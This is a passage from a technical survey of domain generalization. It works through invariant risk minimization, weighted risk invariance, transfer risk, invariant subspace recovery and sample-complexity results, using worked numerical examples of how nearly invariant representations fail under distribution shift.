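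Most of the improvement over pooled training came from CLIP itself. With the small CLIP, the bottleneck added 0.8 to 2.0 points on four benchmarks and nothing on TerraIncognita. These gains relied on target data, which Ruan and colleagues used to choose the training settings. When they used source accuracy instead, the bottleneck changed the results by −0.6 to +0.9 points, and the added network no longer clearly improved on plain frozen CLIP.

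On TerraIncognita, a linear head on frozen CLIP did far worse than pooled training. Ruan and colleagues think CLIP's training data probably did not cover such images. The 76.5% in the last row suggests that the frozen features contain much of the necessary information, but that a head fitted at other camera sites cannot extract it.

Later work suggests that coverage matters more than captions. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested several explanations for CLIP's robustness and concluded that it comes mainly from the choice of training images, with little or no effect from language supervision. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures of domains. CLIP was slightly more robust, but ordinary classifiers sometimes matched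 it when training left out a whole domain, and both became more robust as the mixture grew more diverse. Ruan and colleagues had supported the caption explanation by showing that DINO, an encoder trained without text, did much worse than CLIP, but DINO was also trained on different images, so the comparison can't separate the effect of captions from the effect of the images.

Their theory assumes unlimited source data, places no restriction on the head and characterises only exactly optimal representations. They expect a restricted head to need less coverage.

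### Covering the stable features with several domains

The pipeline pools its training domains, so no single domain has to contain every feature value. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) assume that the training domains together cover every value of the stable features. In their model, as in Ruan and colleagues', unstable features add no information about the label once the stable ones are known.

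If φ ignores the unstable features, a predictor with the lowest risk in every training domain provably also has the lowest risk in every new domain. Without such a φ, this holds if the training domains cover every combination of stable and unstable features. For example, with ten states of the retinal blood vessels and ten kinds of lighting, a predictor fitted on an invariant φ needs training data for the ten states, while a predictor fitted on the full input needs data for all hundred combinations.

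Vuong and colleagues stress that a developer with few training domains can't verify either of these sufficient conditions. They add a necessary condition, that φ must keep all the information about the stable features, and argue that methods that strongly enforce invariance often violate it. This would help explain why such methods have not consistently beaten pooled training.

Restricting the head can reduce the coverage needed, but whether it does depends on the task. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) proves that, without overlapping support for the stable features, no algorithm can guarantee success in linear classification, while linear regression can still succeed. In regression, if the true relation is a straight line, data on any interval determine the whole line. In classification, the data may leave the threshold undetermined.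 Suppose the label switches at φ = 0.5 and the training data cover only values from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1. Every threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 classifies the training data perfectly, but a threshold of 0.41 misclassifies every new example between 0.41 and 0.5.

Values outside the training support can also be harmless. In the same example, every threshold in the gap correctly classifies values between 2 and 3. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) therefore replaces overlapping support with the weaker requirement that every linear head optimal on the pooled training data is also optimal in the new domain. This requirement is nearly the conclusion we want to prove, so it helps mainly when a developer knows something about the geometry of the classes.

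### When the head has the wrong form

A restricted head can fail even when φ is exactly invariant. Suppose that E[Y | φ] = φ² in every domain and the head must be a straight line. In one domain φ is uniform on [0, 1], and the line with the lowest squared error is

φ − 1/6

In another domain φ is uniform on [1, 2], and the best line is

3φ − 13/6

Apart from noise in Y, each line has a mean squared error of 1/180, or about 0.006, in its own domain. Using the first line in the second domain raises the error to about 1.34. The representation satisfies sufficiency if the noise is also the same everywhere, but no straight line is head-optimal in both domains.

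Matching the supports reduces this error but doesn't remove it. If φ falls in [0, 1] 90% of the time in one domain and 10% of the time in another, and otherwise in [1, 2], the best lines have slopes of 1.62 and 2.38. The first line has an error of 0.26 in the second domain, compared with 0.06 for the best line there. The error remains because the best fit for a misspecified head depends on how common each value of φ is. For an unrestricted head, it is enough that the domains share the same set of values.

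*Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) gives the general rule that the same predictor minimises the risk in the source and the target if the class of predictors contains the true conditional mean, but the two minimisers may differ if it doesn't. The standard remedy is to weight each training example by how much more common its input is in the target. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) traces this remedy to Shimodaira in 2000. For a frozen φ, the weights would be P_new(φ)/P_train(φ). They require unlabelled data from the new domain, and they cannot help with the move from [0, 1] to [1, 2], because the training data contain no examples from the new range to weight.

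*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of problems where the head's form is right, ordinary maximum likelihood on source data reaches the best possible error rate and needs fewer examples than weighted maximum likelihood. It also proves that weighting is minimax optimal under certain kinds of misspecification. A developer could instead fit a more flexible head, such as a quadratic in this example, but that head would again be less constrained where training data are missing.

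### When the stable features shift

The first stage can also go wrong when the frequency of each stable feature changes between domains. Some methods look for stable features by comparing risks across training domains. Risk extrapolation (VREx), for example, penalizes the variance of these risks. But a good head can have unequal risks, as in the earlier example of sharp and blurred scans.

In that example, c is wrong on 5% of sharp scans and 35% of blurred ones. Half the scans are blurred at clinic A and 90% at clinic B, so its error rates are 20% and 32%. Suppose that a predictor based on room brightness has error rates of 25% at clinic A and 27% at clinic B, regardless of sharpness. Both predictors average 26%, but the variance penalty favours the one based on brightness because its error rates are much closer together.

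Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, correct this by comparing weighted risks. They weight each example from A by the density of its stable features at B, and each example from B by the density of its stable features at A:

E_A[p_B(X_inv)·ℓ(f(X), Y)] = E_B[p_A(X_inv)·ℓ(f(X), Y)]

A predictor that uses only stable features satisfies this equation, because both sides then give each value of X_inv the weight p_A·p_B. In the example, c and sharpness are both stable, but only sharpness changes in frequency, so we can leave c out of the weights. For the predictor based on c, the weighted error at A is

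0.5 × 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.16

and it is also 0.16 at B. For brightness the weighted errors are 0.125 and 0.135, so the penalty now favours c.

Wong and colleagues prove a converse for linear regression. If there are more training domains than unstable features, and the domains differ in a sufficiently general way, any linear predictor with equal weighted risks across them has zero coefficients on the unstable features. The risk weights are zero wherever one domain has no data, so the method cannot compare domains whose stable features do not overlap.

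One test of the weighted method used a version of Colored-MNIST in which some digits had noisier labels and the mix of digits differed between domains. VREx gave a larger penalty to a predictor based on the digit (0.0011) than to one based on colour (0.0004). After the colours reversed, accuracy was 51.1% for pooled training, 58.2% for VREx, 61.3% for IRM and 74.7% for the weighted method. Across five real image benchmarks, however, the weighted method averaged 62.5% and pooled training 62.0%. All these figures come from models selected with data from the test domain.

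The weights are hard to compute in practice because they depend on the stable features, which the method is meant to find. Wong and colleagues alternate between updating the predictor and updating the density estimates, but they give no guarantee that this converges.

### Fitting a head in one domain and scoring it in another

A developer with several labelled domains can test transfer directly. Xu and Jaakkola (2021), in *Learning Representations that Support Robust Transfer of Predictors*, define the transfer risk of φ by fitting a head in each training domain and scoring it in whichever other training domain it does worst:

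T(φ) = Σ_Q max R_P(w_Q∘φ) over training domains P other than Q

Here w_Q is the best head in domain Q. Unlike Ruan and colleagues' idealised risk, T can be estimated from the training domains alone.

The total can be misleading because it combines how well a head transfers with how well the features predict. The table shows the log loss for the two-feature example.

| Feature | Head from training 1, scored in training 2 | Best head for training 2 | Head from training 2, scored in training 1 | Best head for training 1 |
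|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| s | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The transfer risk is 1.00 for c and 0.74 for s, so minimising it would choose the unstable feature. A better check subtracts the loss of the best head for the domain being scored. The gaps are then zero for c and 0.07 and 0.05 for s. The gap must use a loss that responds to probabilities, because under the error rate both heads follow s and the gap disappears. A constant φ also has no gap when the labels are equally common, so the developer must also consider how well the features predict.

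Xu and Jaakkola use transfer risk as a training objective, together with ordinary pooled loss. They prove that some classifiers almost satisfy the IRM penalty but have high transfer risk, and behave like classifiers trained on pooled data on most inputs from sufficiently different domains. On PACS, with a small network, their method averaged 77.5% accuracy, against 74.1% for both pooled training and IRM. On a ten-class version of Colored-MNIST, it reached 78%, against 57% for the other two.

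Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, ran the same kind of check on 15 frozen encoders, using images of white blood cells from four public datasets. They scored linear heads by macro-F1, which balances missed and false detections and gives each cell type equal weight. Heads fitted on one dataset scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on other images from that dataset, but 34% to 72% lower on the remaining datasets. DinoBloom-L ranked first among the encoders on the source dataset but tenth on one of the others.

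DinoBloom's training data included all three target datasets. Training the first stage on the target's images was therefore not enough to make heads transfer, although Sharma and Tapadiva caution that their data cannot separate the effects of this exposure and the scanner.

The results also depended on the type of head. Across the 12 pairs of source and target datasets, the median correlation between an encoder's rank on the source and its rank on the target was 0.45 with linear heads and 0.65 with heads that copy the label of the nearest training image. A developer should therefore run the check with the type of head that users will fit.

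Whether a head appears to transfer also depends on the score used. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) fitted linear heads to predict the positions of objects from frozen image features in one visual style and tested them in another, after centring the features in each style. For animals, the predicted and true positions had rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.84 across styles. But the features had different scales in the two styles, and R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean, fell as low as −58.8. Such a head would be useful for ranking cases in a new domain, but its numerical outputs would need rescaling before they could be used.

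## Whether the training domains can identify an invariant representation

Comparing heads between training domains can only reveal features that behave differently in those domains. If s had matched the label 90% of the time in both training domains of the two-feature example, no amount of data from them would have shown that s was unstable. The training domains identify an invariant representation if every representation that satisfies the invariance condition in them also satisfies it in the other domains where the predictor may be used. Most of the theory assumes unlimited data from each domain, so any failure comes from the choice of domains.

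The question has a fairly complete answer when the stable and unstable features are separate columns of the data. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, assumes that no domain changes how the label arises from its direct causes, and calls a set S of features invariant if it satisfies sufficiency across the training domains. The direct causes always form an invariant set. Patel proves that the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every direct cause and no direct or indirect effect of the label, if P(Y | X_S) differs between some pair of training domains

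- whenever S includes an effect of the label;
- whenever S omits a direct cause.

These conditions come close to assuming the conclusion, but separating them is useful because a developer's data may satisfy only one. Several feature sets can be invariant, but the best head makes the same predictions on all of them, because the other permitted features add no information once the direct causes are known. The first condition fits retinal photographs poorly, because the damaged vessels are a stable effect of the disease.

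A learned representation is harder to identify because the first stage can combine features, and a combination can look stable across the training domains even when the individual features are not.

### Unstable features that cancel out

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study this problem in a Gaussian model. The label y is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. Given y, the stable features z_c and the unstable features z_e are independent:

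z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c²·I), z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e²·I)

Only μ_e and σ_e² change between domains. There are d_e unstable features and E training domains. The developer sees an input x = f(z_c, z_e), where f is an unknown function that loses no information. In the linear theorems, f and φ are both linear.

Suppose a feature t has mean y·m and variance V given y, and the labels are equally common. The log-odds of y = +1 are then (2m/V)·t. So if m/V is the same in every domain, a single head is optimal on t in all of them, even if m and V both change.

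Suppose there is one stable feature z_c, with mean y and variance 1, and two unstable ones, brightness z₁ and camera wear z₂. At the first clinic, brightness has mean 2y, camera wear has mean zero, and both have variance 1. At the second, brightness has mean zero, camera wear has mean 4y, and both have variance 2. Their sum u = z₁ + z₂ has mean 2y and variance 2 at the first clinic, and mean 4y and variance 4 at the second. The best coefficient on u is 2 at both clinics, so u satisfies IRM's condition exactly, and so does the pair (z_c, u).

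The table gives error rates for the fitted heads. In the last two columns, the unstable features have the opposite relation to the label.

| Representation | Clinic 1 | Clinic 2 | Clinic 1, reversed | Clinic 2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z_c | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| (z_c, u) | 4.2% | 1.3% | 71.8% | 91.0% |
| u | 7.9% | 2.3% | 92.1% | 97.7% |

IRM prefers (z_c, u) to z_c because (z_c, u) has the lower training risk.

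The general construction works in the same way.

1. If E ≤ d_e and the means μ_e are linearly independent, there is a unit vector p with p·μ_e = σ_e²·μ̃ in every training domain, for some number μ̃ > 0. This is a system of E equations in d_e unknowns.
2. The feature p·z_e then has mean y·σ_e²·μ̃ and variance σ_e².
3. Its best coefficient is 2μ̃ in every training domain.
4. Adding p·z_e to z_c gives the head more information about the label, so the risk is strictly lower in every training domain.

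When there are fewer domains than unstable features, φ can also include directions in which all the training means are zero, so it can contain up to d_e + 1 − E unstable dimensions. In another theorem, Rosenfeld and colleagues drop the stable features. The head on p·z_e alone has a lower error rate than the best head on z_c in each training domain where σ_e·μ̃ > ‖μ_c‖/σ_c, as long as the labels are not too unbalanced. The last row of the table is an example.

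### How many domains IRM needs

The other half of the linear theorem covers the case E > d_e. Under "mild non-degeneracy conditions", any linear φ that meets IRM's condition with a non-zero head then uses no unstable features, and the head is optimal in all possible domains. Arjovsky and colleagues' earlier result required more training domains, and they gave no result for fewer than that number.

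The threshold appears to be one domain too low. One of the non-degeneracy conditions requires a certain ratio of variances and means to differ between two domains. With exactly d_e + 1 domains in general position, the means satisfy only one linear relation, and the ratio comes out the same for every domain, so the condition cannot hold. The conclusion can then fail too. Let z_c have mean y and variance 1 as before, and let there be a single unstable feature, with mean 2y and variance 1 in the first domain and mean 3y and variance 3 in the second. Now take

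t = 3z_c + z_e

The representation t has mean 5y and variance 10 in the first domain, and mean 6y and variance 12 in the second. The best coefficient on t is 1 in both domains, and the error rates are 5.7% and 4.2%, compared with 15.9% for z_c. Two domains were therefore not enough to exclude one unstable feature. If the unstable feature's mean became −3y in the second domain, t would be useless. With d_e + 2 domains whose means and variances are in general position, the equations have no such solution, and the theorem holds.

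In a simulation by Rosenfeld and colleagues with six unstable features, IRM performed about as well as pooled training with up to about six domains, and much better under reversal with seven or more. The bad solutions at seven domains exist only for some parameter values, and an optimiser may not find them. Optimisation was unstable and often converged to the pooled solution unless the penalty weight and learning rate were carefully tuned.

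One extra domain matters little in practice, because the number of training domains needed grows with the number of unstable features. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more unstable features than training domains. PACS, for example, provides three training domains when one style is held out. Rosenfeld and colleagues' non-linear theorem, which covers representations that are only nearly invariant, is even less favorable.

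### Failures with enough domains

Kamath and colleagues show that IRM can fail in ways that more domains would not fix. Their smallest example has the same form as the two-feature example. The stable feature c is wrong 10% of the time, and the unstable feature s is wrong with probability β, where β = 0.2 in one training domain and β = 0.25 in the other.

The failure comes from IRM's linear form, the condition behind the IRM penalty, in which a head can only rescale the whole prediction. Let the prediction be a when c and s are both +1, and b when c = +1 and s = −1, with the signs reversed when c = −1. Under squared loss, the linear form requires E[φ²] = E[φY], which here is

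a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1)

Both sides of the equation are linear in β, so a pair (a, b) that satisfies it at two values of β satisfies it at every value. One solution is a = b = 0.8, which ignores s. Another is a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, which depends on s. The full IRM condition lets the head change a and b separately, and the best value of each differs between domains, so the condition excludes the second solution.

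The table gives half the mean squared error.

| Predictor | β = 0.2 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear form of IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The linear form has the lower training loss of the two informative IRM solutions, so a developer using it would get a predictor that relies on s more than one from pooled training does. Adding any number of training domains with β below 0.28 does not change the choice. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on a version of Colored-MNIST with these rates, the practical IRM penalty did about as well on the reversed colours as pooled training, rather than worse.

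Full IRM can also find the right set of invariant representations but choose a poor one from it. In another example, the label has mean 0.3·X₁ given X₁ and mean 0.3·X₂ given X₂ in every domain, but how the two features combine varies between domains, so no invariant representation can use both. Each feature is −1, 0 or +1. X₁ is zero a third of the time in every domain, while X₂ is zero with probability 1/3 + 2θ, where θ varies between −1/6 and 1/3. Half the mean squared error is 0.47 for the predictor based on X₁ and 0.47 + 0.09θ for the one based on X₂. If θ is negative in all the training domains, IRM chooses X₂, but the loss of that predictor rises towards 0.50 in domains where X₂ is nearly always zero. Both predictors are head-optimal in every domain, but the one based on X₁ has the lower worst-case risk.

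Kamath and colleagues prove a positive result for inputs and labels that take finitely many values. If the probabilities vary analytically with some parameter of the domain, meaning that their values over any small range of the parameter determine them everywhere, then almost any two training domains identify all the representations that satisfy the full IRM condition. Continuity alone is not enough, even with infinitely many training domains. The result doesn't contradict Rosenfeld and colleagues, because finitely many inputs allow only finitely many essentially different representations, and almost any two domains rule out all the non-invariant ones. The Gaussian model has a continuum of projections, so some non-invariant projection satisfies the condition on whatever training domains the developer has.

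All these results assume exact probabilities. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) calls the IRM problem "doubly underspecified", because developers see only some of the domains and finitely many examples from each. Kamath and colleagues illustrate the problem of finite samples with three domains in which c is wrong 25% of the time and s is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The linear form finds the right predictor. They then change these rates by at most half a percentage point, as sampling might, so that c is wrong 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% of the time. No informative predictor now satisfies the constraint exactly, and the method returns zero for every input. A finite penalty weight tolerates small violations, but the developer has to decide how large a violation to attribute to chance.

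### Recovering the stable subspace directly

The bad projections in the Gaussian model pass IRM's test because that test looks only at the best head. In the two-clinic example, the mean of u given the label doubles between clinics, which a method that compared the features themselves would notice. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, use this extra information. Their simplest algorithm works as follows:

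1. In each training domain, average the inputs with label +1.
2. Find the directions in which these averages differ between domains. In the Gaussian model the stable features contribute the same amount to every average, so all the differences come from unstable features.
3. Choose φ to be a linear projection that removes those directions.
4. Fit an ordinary linear head on φ(X) by pooled training.

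This algorithm is the two-stage pipeline with a first stage that uses only averages and an eigendecomposition, so it can't get stuck in a poor local solution. The averages from E domains differ in at most E − 1 directions, so the algorithm needs d_e + 1 domains. At the two clinics, it would remove one direction and leave 2z₁ + z₂, which has mean 4y at both.

A second algorithm compares the domains' covariance matrices given the label. If σ_e² differs between two domains, the difference between their matrices is zero in the stable directions and non-zero in every unstable one. Between the two clinics, the variances of z₁ and z₂ rise from 1 to 2 while that of z_c stays at 1, so two domains are enough to identify both unstable features. This result depends heavily on the model, in which all unstable features have the same variance, so their variances change together. The algorithm would miss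 a feature whose mean changed but whose variance did not.

Each of the k classes supplies its own E − 1 directions, so fewer domains are enough if the classes don't duplicate one another. For 100 unstable features and ten classes, the number of domains needed falls from 101 to 11.

| Method | What it compares between domains | Training domains needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear IRM | Best head | d_e + 1 as published; d_e + 2 to exclude the example above |
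| Subspace recovery, two classes | Mean of the inputs given the label | d_e + 1 |
| Subspace recovery, two classes | Covariance of the inputs given the label | 2 |
| Subspace recovery, k classes | Means for every class | d_e/k, rounded up, plus 1 |
| Subspace recovery, numerical label | Regression version of the method | d_e + 1 |

The regression result assumes that the label is an exact linear function of the stable features. The guarantee in every row also assumes unlimited data. Wang and colleagues also applied the method to features from trained networks, where the Gaussian model is at best an approximation, and report that it consistently raised worst-case accuracy.

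If σ_e² were the same at both clinics, the covariances would not help either. Some combination of z₁ and z₂ would then have the same distribution given the label at both clinics, as z_c does, and no method could determine from these data whether that combination or z_c would stay stable elsewhere.

### Splitting the features into two independent parts

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) aims to remove the dependence on the number of domains by learning a second representation ψ alongside φ. Together, φ and ψ must keep all the input's information about the label, and they must be independent given the label within each domain. φ must also meet an invariance condition like IRM's. During training, separate heads for each domain use both representations, so unstable information can go into ψ. After training, the developer keeps only φ and its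 head.

They state that these conditions make φ recover exactly the stable causes of the label. The proof assumes that any unstable feature in φ would break invariance between the training domains, but the projection p does not break it. At the two clinics, let φ = (z_c, z₁ + z₂) and ψ = z₁ − z₂. Together φ and ψ determine all three features, they are independent given the label, and φ has the same best head at both clinics. All the conditions therefore hold, but φ still uses brightness and camera wear.

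Salaudeen and Koyejo acknowledge a related failure, in which a representation of only the label's effects has an invariant head, so either representation could end up as φ. They suggest checking whether the heads for different domains are interchangeable. Their independence condition doesn't make up for missing domains, but it may still help stop φ from dropping stable causes, because two causes of a label usually become dependent once the label is known and so can't easily be split between φ and ψ.

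### Using unlabelled inputs from the new domain

Inputs from the target domain can show which directions are changing, even without labels. Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, use one labelled source domain and unlabelled target inputs. In their linear model, a hidden variable H affects both the inputs and the label, and only its distribution changes:

X = ΘZ + ΔH + noise, Y = β·X + γ·H + noise

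Since nothing else changes, the difference D between the target and source matrices of E[XXᵀ] is zero except in the directions Δ through which H reaches the inputs. The method learns a projection V and a linear head α together by minimising

source squared error + υ·‖α‖² + (η/2)·‖VᵀDV‖²

The last term penalises projections that include changing directions.

The objective has many local solutions. Assuming that H varies more in the target than in the source, Dharmakeerthi and colleagues prove that at nearly all of these solutions, the largest cosine between a direction in V and a direction in Δ is at most a constant times 1/(υη²)^(1/6). This bound shrinks slowly, since halving it requires an eightfold increase in η. At the same solutions, the gap between target and source risk exceeds that of a perfectly invariant predictor by an amount that shrinks like η^(−2/3). With n samples from each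 domain, the estimation error in the objective is of order 1/√n, multiplied by a factor that grows with η, so stronger penalties need more data.

A small gap between the two risks does not guarantee a low target risk. Suppose H has the same variance in every direction and accounts for half the variance of the affected inputs in the source and 80% in the target. Let H's effect on the label through the inputs be κ times its direct effect. A condition in the paper then implies that the invariant predictor beats ordinary regression on the source only if κ lies between −1.1 and −0.5, so the two effects must at least partly oppose each other. Otherwise, the discarded directions are worth keeping even though their relation to the label has changed.

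The results on real data are consistent with this. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues predicted burned area in forest fires, bicycle rentals and wine quality, with shifts between seasons or from white wine to red. On every dataset, some settings of η and υ predicted better than ordinary regression, including the ones chosen by a rule that used no target labels. For forest fires and bicycle rentals, other settings gave no improvement.

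### How many examples each domain needs

Adding examples and adding domains solve different problems. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) reports simulations in which its method improved as the number of differing domains grew, by more than the larger sample could explain, while a regression on the pooled data improved little.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, derive the rate in a linear Gaussian model with d features, of which a k-dimensional subspace is stable. With n examples in each of E domains, the best achievable squared error in estimating the subspace is of order

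k(d − k)/(nE)

where k(d − k) is the number of parameters needed to specify the subspace. Let γ measure how far the means of the unstable features move between domains. When the shifts come through the label, recovery becomes feasible at a sample size per domain of about

n* ∝ k(d − k)/(E·γ²)

Doubling γ therefore cuts the required n to a quarter, so a few very different hospitals can be more useful than many similar ones. If γ is zero, the stable subspace may be impossible to identify, however large n is.

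By the formula for n*, a larger n can make up for a smaller E only if E is at least d − k + 1. The formula assumes that the means move in every unstable direction, and the means of E domains differ in at most E − 1 directions. Subspace recovery from means requires the same minimum number of domains.

Computation may be another obstacle. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with two domains and one stable direction that an exhaustive search can solve with a polynomial number of examples. But any polynomial-time algorithm of similar accuracy would solve a sparse recovery problem that they assume is hard. This worst-case result depends on that assumption, so it doesn't show that ordinary image data are this difficult.

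For features in separate columns, Patel gives a bound with two parts. The number of examples needed to screen the candidate features grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Estimating P(Y | X_S) in each domain is harder. Its error shrinks like n^(−b), where n is the size of the smallest domain and b is at most 1/2. Non-invariant sets must also differ from invariance by more than this error. Testing even one set for invariance is difficult in practice. Two natural tests should wrongly reject an invariant set 5% of the time, but one did so in 49% of cases and the other in all of them. The test Patel chose still rejected invariant sets somewhat too often.

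Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, proposes a simpler rule for pooled training, in which the number of examples needed per domain falls like 1/E towards a fixed minimum. The rule is meant to apply even if each domain has its own Bayes predictor, but the proof assumes that the pooled predictor fits the training data at least as well as separate predictors fitted to each domain, when in fact the separate predictors fit at least as well as the pooled one. If a binary feature equals the label in half the domains and is its opposite in the other half, any single predictor is wrong about half the time on average, however many domains and examples the developer collects.

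## How a nearly invariant representation can fail

With finite data, a developer has to tolerate some violation of the invariance condition. No tolerance is safe in general, because the size of the measured violation does not reliably predict the error of a head later fitted on the representation.

### Shrinking the unstable feature

In the two-feature example, let φ(c, s) = (c, 0.01·s). A developer who compares the average features for each label will find almost no difference between the training domains. Among examples with y = +1, the first coordinate averages 0.6 in both domains, and the second coordinate averages 0.009 in the first domain and 0.007 in the second.

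A linear head on φ gives log-odds of w₁·c + 0.01·w₂·s. We already know that the best log-odds on the pooled data are c·ln 4 + s·ln 9, so pooled training sets

w₁ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and w₂ = ln 9 / 0.01 ≈ 219.7

The result is exactly the pooled predictor, with an accuracy of 0.9 in training and 0.1 in deployment. The same happens for φ = (c, t·s) with any nonzero t, because the head multiplies the second coordinate by ln 9 / t, which cancels t. With an unconstrained head, the deployment log loss is therefore 1.51 for every nonzero t and drops to 0.50 only when s is removed completely, at t = 0.

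A penalty on the squared gap between the averages is 0.04·t², so shrinking t can make it as small as we like without changing the predictions. If the first stage trains its own head alongside φ, it can bring the penalty close to zero by shrinking t and enlarging the head's weight.

Total variation distance avoids this problem because it ignores scale. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Between the two training domains, the distributions of φ(X) given the label differ by 0.10 on this measure for every non-zero t. Even this can look reassuring, because if the domains are equally large, the best possible domain classifier would be right only 55% of the time using φ(X) and the label, and 53% using φ(X) alone.

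This compensation is why Arjovsky and colleagues did not penalise the distance between heads. Their example has a stable X₁ and an unstable X₂. With φ = (X₁, t·X₂), the squared distance between the invariant head (1, 0) and the best head in their first training domain is 0.83·(1 + 1/t²). It rises from 1.65 at t = 1 to about 8,300 at t = 0.01, but is zero at t = 0. Gradient descent on this penalty from t = 1 would therefore increase t. Arjovsky and colleagues report that even severe regularisation of the least-squares heads did not fix this.

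Their slope penalty is 100·t² in the same setting (up to a constant factor), so it does decrease as t shrinks toward zero. But it can also be reduced without changing the predictions, by multiplying φ by a small number and dividing the head by the same number. They prevented this by fixing the head.

However, the protection from a fixed head is lost if the second stage replaces that head. Suppose IRM returns φ = 0.6·c + 0.01·s in the two-feature example. With squared loss, the IRM penalty summed over the two training domains is about 0.00004, compared with 0.05 for the predictor 0.8·s. But φ takes four values, one for each combination of c and s. A decision tree fitted to φ in the second stage can treat them separately, and would recover the pooled predictor.

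### What a norm penalty on the head changes

Suppose the developer adds a penalty of κ·(w₁² + w₂²) to the average log loss when fitting the head on (c, t·s). Giving s an effective weight of b requires w₂ = b/t, which adds a penalty of κ·b²/t². At t = 0.01, this is 10,000 times the penalty for the same weight on c. The head follows c instead of s once κ exceeds about 0.0000044. At κ = 0.0001, the effective weights are 1.33 on c and 0.12 on s. In deployment, the head then has an accuracy of 0.8 and a log loss of 0.53, which is nearly as good as removing s.

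Stopping the training early has a similar effect. Gradient descent from zero changes the effective weight on s at a rate proportional to t², so the weight changes about 10,000 times more slowly at t = 0.01 than at t = 1. A developer who stops early could get a safe head without knowing why, and another team that trained longer on the same φ would get an unsafe one.

This protection depends entirely on s being small relative to c. If t = 1, the penalty applies equally to both features and the head always gives s the larger weight. Many developers standardise each feature to unit variance before fitting a head, which multiplies the second coordinate by roughly 100 and undoes the protection. Whitening, which also removes correlations between features, has the same effect. Whoever publishes φ usually cannot control this step, so a small scale is weak evidence that φ is safe to share.

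### Leaving the unstable features where training rarely looks

A scale-free measure would not have caught the next failure. Rosenfeld and colleagues return to their Gaussian model, with stable features z_c and unstable features z_e, but no longer require the input or φ to be linear. For simplicity, let the unstable features have variance 1. For any number ε > 1, they construct φ as follows:

1. Around each training mean μ_e, and around its opposite −μ_e, draw a ball of radius √(ε·d_e) in the space of the unstable features. Both balls are necessary because the features centre on μ_e for one label and on −μ_e for the other.
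2. If z_e lies in any of the balls, output (z_c, 0).
3. Otherwise, output (z_c, z_e).
4. Use the head that pooled training would choose if it saw all the features.

Inside the balls, the predictor is the best one that uses only stable features. Outside them, it is the pooled predictor. Almost all the training data lie inside, because the squared distance of z_e from its mean averages d_e and rarely strays far from that in high dimensions. The fraction of training examples outside the balls is at most

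p = exp(−d_e·min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8)

For d_e = 1000 and ε = 1.5, the exponent is −1000 × 0.25/8 = −31.25, so p is about 3 in 10¹⁴. A developer would need nearly 40 trillion examples to expect one outside the balls.

The IRM penalty is correspondingly tiny. The head's weights on z_e affect the training risk only outside the balls, so the slope of the risk is of order p, and its square is of order p². Rosenfeld and colleagues bound the average penalty by a constant times

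p²·(C·d_e + average of ‖μ_e‖²)

where C depends only on ε. If the squared means are also around 1000, the terms in their proof come to about 10⁻²³. The construction passes other tests too. The error rates of the predictor can differ between training domains by at most p, so the variance penalty of VREx is at most p²/4. Given the label, the total variation distance between the features in any two training domains is at most p, and no domain classifier, however good, could find more.

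Now take a new domain whose mean μ_new is at a distance of at least

(√ε + δ)·√d_e

from every training mean and every opposite, for some δ > 0. The predictor then matches the pooled predictor on all but a fraction q of the new examples, where

q = (2E/(√π·δ))·exp(−δ²)

and E is the number of training domains. The worst case is a reversal, in which μ_new is a negative combination of the training means. If the pooled head is reasonably well aligned with the unstable features in every training domain, and the reversed evidence is strong enough to outweigh the stable evidence, the error rate exceeds 0.975 − q. With three training domains and δ = 3, q is about 0.0001, so the predictor is wrong on more than 97% of the new examples.

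This failure requires a new domain that is reversed and whose mean also lies outside the balls. Reversing one training domain is not enough, because its mean would then be −μ_e, the centre of one of the balls, and φ would still hide the unstable features.

The new domain doesn't have to be as far away as the theorem suggests. With the numbers above, the stated condition requires a distance of 134, while two means drawn at random from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions are about 45 apart. The required distance is far too large because the proof gives the noise in a single direction a variance of d_e, when it should be 1. If D is the distance between the new mean and the centre of a ball, a new example's squared distance from that centre averages D² + d_e. This exceeds the ball's squared radius of 1,500 once D is above about 22. At D = 30, fewer than one new example in a million would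 fall inside the ball, so an ordinary new domain, at a distance of about 45, could be far enough away.

### Whether training would find such a representation

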